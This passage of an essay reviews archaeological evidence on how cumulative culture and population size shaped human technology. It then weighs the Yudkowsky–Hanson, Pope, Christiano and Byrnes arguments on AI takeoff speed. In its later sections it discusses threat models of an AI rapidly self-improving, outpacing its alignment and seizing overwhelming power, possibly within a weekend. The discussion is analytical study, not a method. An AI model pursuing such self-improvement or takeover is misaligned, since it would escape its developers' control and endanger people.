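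Henrich applies the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait in Australia had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Some stone tools improved over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

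Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up these tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that climate isn't the whole explanation, but it covers only two places. Henrich also had no measurements of *a* and *b* for real skills, so the model can't be used to calculate how many people it takes to keep making bone tools.

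Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) applied the idea to the Stone Age in *Late Pleistocene demography and the appearance of modern human behavior*. They simulated many small groups with people moving between them, and found that higher density or more movement allowed skills to accumulate. The genetic estimates they used for past population sizes suggest that Europe at the start of the Upper Paleolithic was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa was when modern behavior first appeared there, about 45,000 years earlier. They concluded that population can explain the timing without any improvement in the brain. But these estimates are rough, and the South African shellfish suggest that people were few when they made some of the most advanced early objects.

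Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticized both models in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Their main theoretical objection is that the result depends on people copying the most skilled. If everyone copies only their parents, a random person or the majority, larger populations do not develop more complex tools. They also cite studies of recent hunter-gatherers that found no significant relationship between population size and toolkit complexity.

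In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that Henrich's paper had already dealt with copying from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by *p*. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same. There is also evidence that people seek out skilled teachers. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. In several laboratory experiments, larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. Henrich and colleagues also argue that the studies of hunter-gatherers counted the wrong people, because a small group in regular contact with its neighbors can draw on a much larger pool of knowledge.

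The reply answers the theoretical objection well. Its answer on the hunter-gatherer data is also fair, but that answer makes the theory hard to test on the Stone Age, because nobody can count how many people were sharing knowledge 80,000 years ago.

The population explanation also has to explain why populations stayed small for so long. A population that grows by only 0.1 percent a year doubles in about 700 years and becomes more than 20,000 times larger in 10,000 years. Climate, disease, lack of food or something else must have repeatedly stopped this growth, and the model does not include it.

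Cumulative culture seems to be much older than modern humans. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites. Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used one to six steps, which is within the range that chimpanzees, beginners and random flaking can produce. Between then and 600,000 years ago they used four to seven, and afterwards as many as 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that by about 600,000 years ago people relied on knowledge that had built up over generations.

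Brains were also growing during this period, so the result does not show whether larger brains or cumulative culture came first. But it means that people could build on earlier knowledge for more than half a million years before anyone lived in a city, so cumulative culture alone was evidently not enough to make change fast.

### From objects to minds

Almost everyone in this debate infers what people could think from the objects they left. Stibbard-Hawkes tested this inference on three groups of African foragers whose minds are certainly modern: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. Ethnographers had recorded 256 kinds of object among them. Stibbard-Hawkes worked out which would survive in the ground under normal conditions, and which of those an archaeologist might take as evidence of symbolism.

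Only seven symbolic objects from the three groups contained a durable part, not counting those with traded materials such as metal and plastic. One was a rattle whose shell fragments would not look like human work. Five others included beads, mostly of ostrich eggshell. The seventh, and the only one from the Mbuti, was a ritual trumpet, sometimes made of ivory or horn but more often of wood. The Mbuti also paint elaborate designs on bark cloth, and Hadza children make dolls from unfired clay, but none of these would survive.

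So a group can have myths, music and complex language and leave almost no sign of them. This seriously weakens Klein's argument from missing objects but does not refute it. Stibbard-Hawkes counted the kinds of object people made, not how many of each, and one necklace can leave hundreds of beads. Three groups over a few decades are also a small sample. Across a whole continent over 100,000 years, some people should have chosen durable materials, and the scattered early beads suggest that some did.

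Shea thinks archaeologists should give up the search for modern behavior and study why people chose different tools in different conditions. In *Homo sapiens Is as Homo sapiens Was* (2011), he compared stone tools from early *Homo sapiens* sites in East Africa with those from after 50,000 years ago and found no significant difference in how much they varied. His comparison covers only stone tools, so it cannot show that art or social life varied as much in the earlier period.

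Karel Kuipers, Hub Zwart and Marie Soressi (2026) criticize the opposite inference, which treats a surviving object as evidence of a mind that used symbols. *Symbolism Without Symbols?* argues that a symbol depends on a social convention, and that archaeologists have no access to the conventions of people who left no writing. A pierced shell might have marked a person's group, or its wearer might simply have liked it. Archaeologists who call it a symbol may be creating a meaning instead of recovering one. Kuipers and colleagues add that many animals would count as symbol users by the same criteria.

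This is as much a problem for McBrearty and Brooks as for Klein. Klein infers from the absence of beads that people lacked modern minds, while McBrearty and Brooks treat beads as evidence that people had them. Neither inference is safe, so the objects cannot establish whether the capacity arose suddenly or slowly. They are better evidence of what people had learned to make. Heat-treated stone and the number of steps needed to make a tool are especially useful, because archaeologists can reconstruct how people made something without knowing what it meant to them.

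## Brains or culture: what human dominance implies for AI takeoff

Archaeologists have to infer what extinct people could do from what those people left in the ground. Writers on AI takeoff mostly compare humans with chimpanzees, which researchers can still observe and test. These writers disagree about how much of the gap between the two species comes from the individual human brain and how much from what humans have learned from one another.

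### Yudkowsky's argument from the brain

Yudkowsky's argument begins with how little the brain seems to have changed. By his figures it grew threefold, and the prefrontal cortex sixfold, but the gap in achievement is far larger. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarizes a later debate, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no dramatic result, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who took over the world. Yudkowsky thinks a few changes set off a cascade in which each one made others possible. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he compared this to a phone number, which does not reach the person at all if only 90 percent of the digits are right.

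The threefold figure is fairly safe. Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* also puts human brains at about three times the size of those of living great apes. The sixfold figure is less safe. Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved* reports that Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues have questioned the evidence that the human frontal cortex is disproportionately large. If they are right, our brains are closer to enlarged ape brains than Yudkowsky supposed, but that doesn't clearly hurt his case. He could say that an even smaller change had enormous effects, while Hanson could say that the explanation must lie outside the brain.

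Yudkowsky also argues that evolution did not run into sharply diminishing returns on the way to humans. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The brain's energy use is further evidence. The brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy, yet brains kept growing. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, any improvement in the brain's efficiency should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy.

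The growth of human brains is good evidence that more thinking continued to help, but it doesn't show why. A larger brain is more useful to someone who can learn cooking, hunting and toolmaking from others than to someone who must discover everything alone. Both Yudkowsky and Hanson would therefore expect brains to grow.

Yudkowsky adds that AI could improve itself in a loop, which evolution could not do. He compares this loop to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one.

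Hanson replied with the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system. Engelbart wanted tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were years ahead of their time, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart improved too small a part of the work, since he could make typing easier but couldn't improve the part of the brain that has the ideas. If a tool accounts for 5 percent of a team's performance, making it 50 percent better improves the whole by only 2.5 percent. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25 percent, which is much more likely to lead to further gains.

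### Hanson's argument from culture

Hanson thinks the main human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Language let people pass on knowledge more precisely, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture gives only minor benefits until it has enough support, so a species slightly above the threshold could pull far ahead of one slightly below it, without any large difference in brain design.

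Hanson finds some support for this in growth rates. He argued in 2011 (recorded in Hanson and Yudkowsky) that whatever first set humans apart made their population grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately let them support a larger one. He infers that all three changes helped innovations spread. The inference is weakest for the earliest change, since nobody has good population figures for the first humans.

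The spread of innovations is also why Hanson doubts that one AI project would take over. Chimpanzees could not copy human culture or trade with the people who had it, so humans kept nearly all the gains. He estimates that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking new land and half from locals copying and interbreeding with them. Industrial methods spread to others even faster, and the countries that pioneered them depended on trade with everyone else. If an AI company develops a new method, rivals can copy it, hire the company's staff or buy its product, so the company is more like an early industrial country than like the first humans.

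In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson answered that most animals cannot be domesticated, and that chimpanzees may lack the right social instincts more than they lack intelligence. His answer could explain why laboratories don't employ chimpanzees as assistants, but it doesn't explain well why even Kanzi, an ape who picked up remarkable skills while growing up among people, made no discoveries. Individual brains clearly matter, but Yudkowsky's question doesn't show that one or two changes to them were enough to account for the difference.

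They also disagree about whether a similar jump could happen again. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, takes Hanson's side and describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and later theories are refinements. Vinding adds that most of this leap took place between early humans and people today, through culture. Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument that every invention happens only once, so past thresholds are no reason to think there are none ahead. Software can copy skills directly, which people still cannot do, so humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge.

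Yudkowsky's reply is persuasive, but it shows only that another threshold is possible. The human case gives no evidence of where that threshold would be.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent, though he still thought the danger deserved some people's attention. Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent, a minimum well below even odds.

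Hanson also said he would worry more if someone worked out how to copy a human brain into software when computers were already cheap. The first team to succeed could then run a great many copies at once. The threshold would be sharp, because a copy that is almost right does not work at all. He thought this order of events unlikely, but it is an overhang of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Toddlers and apes

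Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested the two explanations more directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze and understanding what someone intended.

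The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes 33 to 36 percent. So at an age when children reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do, they are already much better at learning from other people.

This fits Hanson's account better than the view that humans are simply more intelligent in every way. But a talent for social learning is also a feature of the brain, and evolution must have produced it. If a modest change to that one ability made everything else possible, Yudkowsky would also be partly right.

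Toddlers are also a poor guide to adults. A child of two and a half has many years of brain growth ahead, and the prefrontal cortex is among the last parts to mature. Many of the apes were much older, so equal scores don't rule out a large difference in adult reasoning. The children had also spent two years among people who talked to them and taught them, so their scores already partly reflect culture. The experimenters were human, which probably helped the children most on the social tasks. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would compare adult chimpanzees with adult humans who had grown up without culture.

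### Pope's argument from wasted learning

If culture made most of the difference, the next question is whether AI could make a similar jump. Some researchers who work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden and general gain in an AI's capabilities that its alignment does not keep up with. They often cite human history as an example, because evolution improved brains slowly and then human abilities grew rapidly within a few thousand generations.

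In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes reach the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if people pass on only one in 10,000 of their brains' updates, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. Human history is therefore a case of overhang, because the ability to learn already existed and what had been missing was culture to pass the learning on.

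The arithmetic is less informative than it looks, because it counts very different things as one update each. A brain update might record where someone left a spear, while a generation of selection acts on thousands of genes across a population. Neither count measures useful knowledge. The figure of one in 10,000 is also only an illustration.

The archaeological record also poses a problem for Pope's argument. Toolmakers seem to have relied on accumulated knowledge by about 600,000 years ago, yet many toolkits then changed little for tens of thousands of years. This is hard to explain if culture evolved 100,000 times faster than genes as soon as people could pass on knowledge. Henrich's population threshold could explain it, because small groups lose skills as well as gain them, but that would mean rapid progress required a large enough population as well as the ability to pass on knowledge.

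Pope's argument about AI does not depend on the exact ratio. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting what they learned and keeping only a slight change to the design. They train new models largely from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old runs would not help much. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest.

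Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or collect new training data that gives them further abilities. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave developers time to experiment.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Pope's history is speculative at best. Animals already had ways to pass things on without genes, including imitation, teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and the means already existed, it is strange that evolution didn't make more use of them for so long. Perhaps people lacked a particular discovery, such as symbolic language, and culture began to evolve by itself once they had it. A system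 that needs one specific discovery can change very suddenly when that discovery is made.

Kulveit is right that nobody knows enough about how culture took off to rule this out. The animal examples are less convincing, because a young beaver learns very little from a dam, and monkeys with mirror neurons are not good imitators. Being able to pass on a few habits is very different from being able to pass on the instructions for making a kayak.

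The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's conclusion that, once we understand the human jump, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI at all. If civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, he argues, people would surely have taken that as some evidence for gradual AI progress, so the sudden jump that did occur must be at least slight evidence against it. He also thinks AI systems doing AI research would be very much like humans teaching other humans, the process Pope credits with the original jump.

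The first objection is correct but doesn't show that the evidence is strong. If Pope is right about the mechanism and AI training lacks it, the example is much weaker evidence. The second objection is more serious because it makes Pope's exception the main case.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, explains the jump differently. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or accumulating culture. Fairly simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but selection did not favor those changes because they would not have helped a chimpanzee survive. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and has its sales jump overnight.

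AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and constantly look for improvements. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, someone will probably find it early. Christiano therefore expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before AI that is great at it. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

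Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected people for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains were general enough to build nuclear plants. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality. This is a large concession, because if the human curve got its shape from what evolution happened to be selecting for, we can infer little about AI from its suddenness. His argument still supports the weaker claim that a mind can be much more general than the tasks that shaped it.

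In *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) restated the human analogy in a way that depends less on the speed of evolution. Over thousands of years, people developed language, science and technology without anyone giving them training data. They came up with ideas, kept the ones that worked and built on them. Byrnes thinks an AI that could learn in this open-ended way would differ importantly from a language model trained on human writing. His version avoids much of Pope's objection because it relies on humans' ability to learn this way rather than on how wastefully evolution produced that ability. But it gives no reason to think that AI would acquire the ability all at once.

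### AI progress since the debate

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build them, which is a mild form of the feedback Pope allowed for. They take over much more of the work than Engelbart's mouse did.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI can feed its gains back into AI research, and Engelbart's failure is now a weaker argument against it. But even a doubled rate of progress would be far slower than Yudkowsky's scenario as Hanson once described it, a takeover that might need only a weekend. A doubling could be the start of an explosion or a gain that levels off. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether each speed-up leads to another at least as large.

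Hanson said in 2011 that most AI successes came from running old methods on cheaper hardware. Language models partly support his view, since neural networks are decades old and developers have made them far more capable by using much more computing power and data. But the transformer, the design behind these models, dates only from 2017, and a single design that improves so many abilities at once is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

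Yudkowsky had long expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware. He also thought that one or two deep insights might be enough, but nobody has settled whether most of the progress came from a few large ideas or thousands of small ones. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence. The cost of training a leading model makes it harder to imagine a small team in a basement overtaking everyone else.

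Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about where AI would get its knowledge. He argued that a machine would have to inherit most of what people already know, because no clever design could rediscover it from nothing. Language models did inherit it, by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson was much less accurate about the method, since he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that would absorb the internet very quickly once it had the right design.

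Hanson's claim that innovations leak to rivals has also held up fairly well. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that AI projects were like separate species, which don't share genes with each other. Yet companies now publish the weights (learned numbers) of capable models, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind, whereas chimpanzees have not caught up with humans in millions of years.

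The lag understates the leaders' advantage, because the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models and keep some of their methods secret. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. If progress doubles in speed, a rival three months behind is missing improvements that used to take six months.
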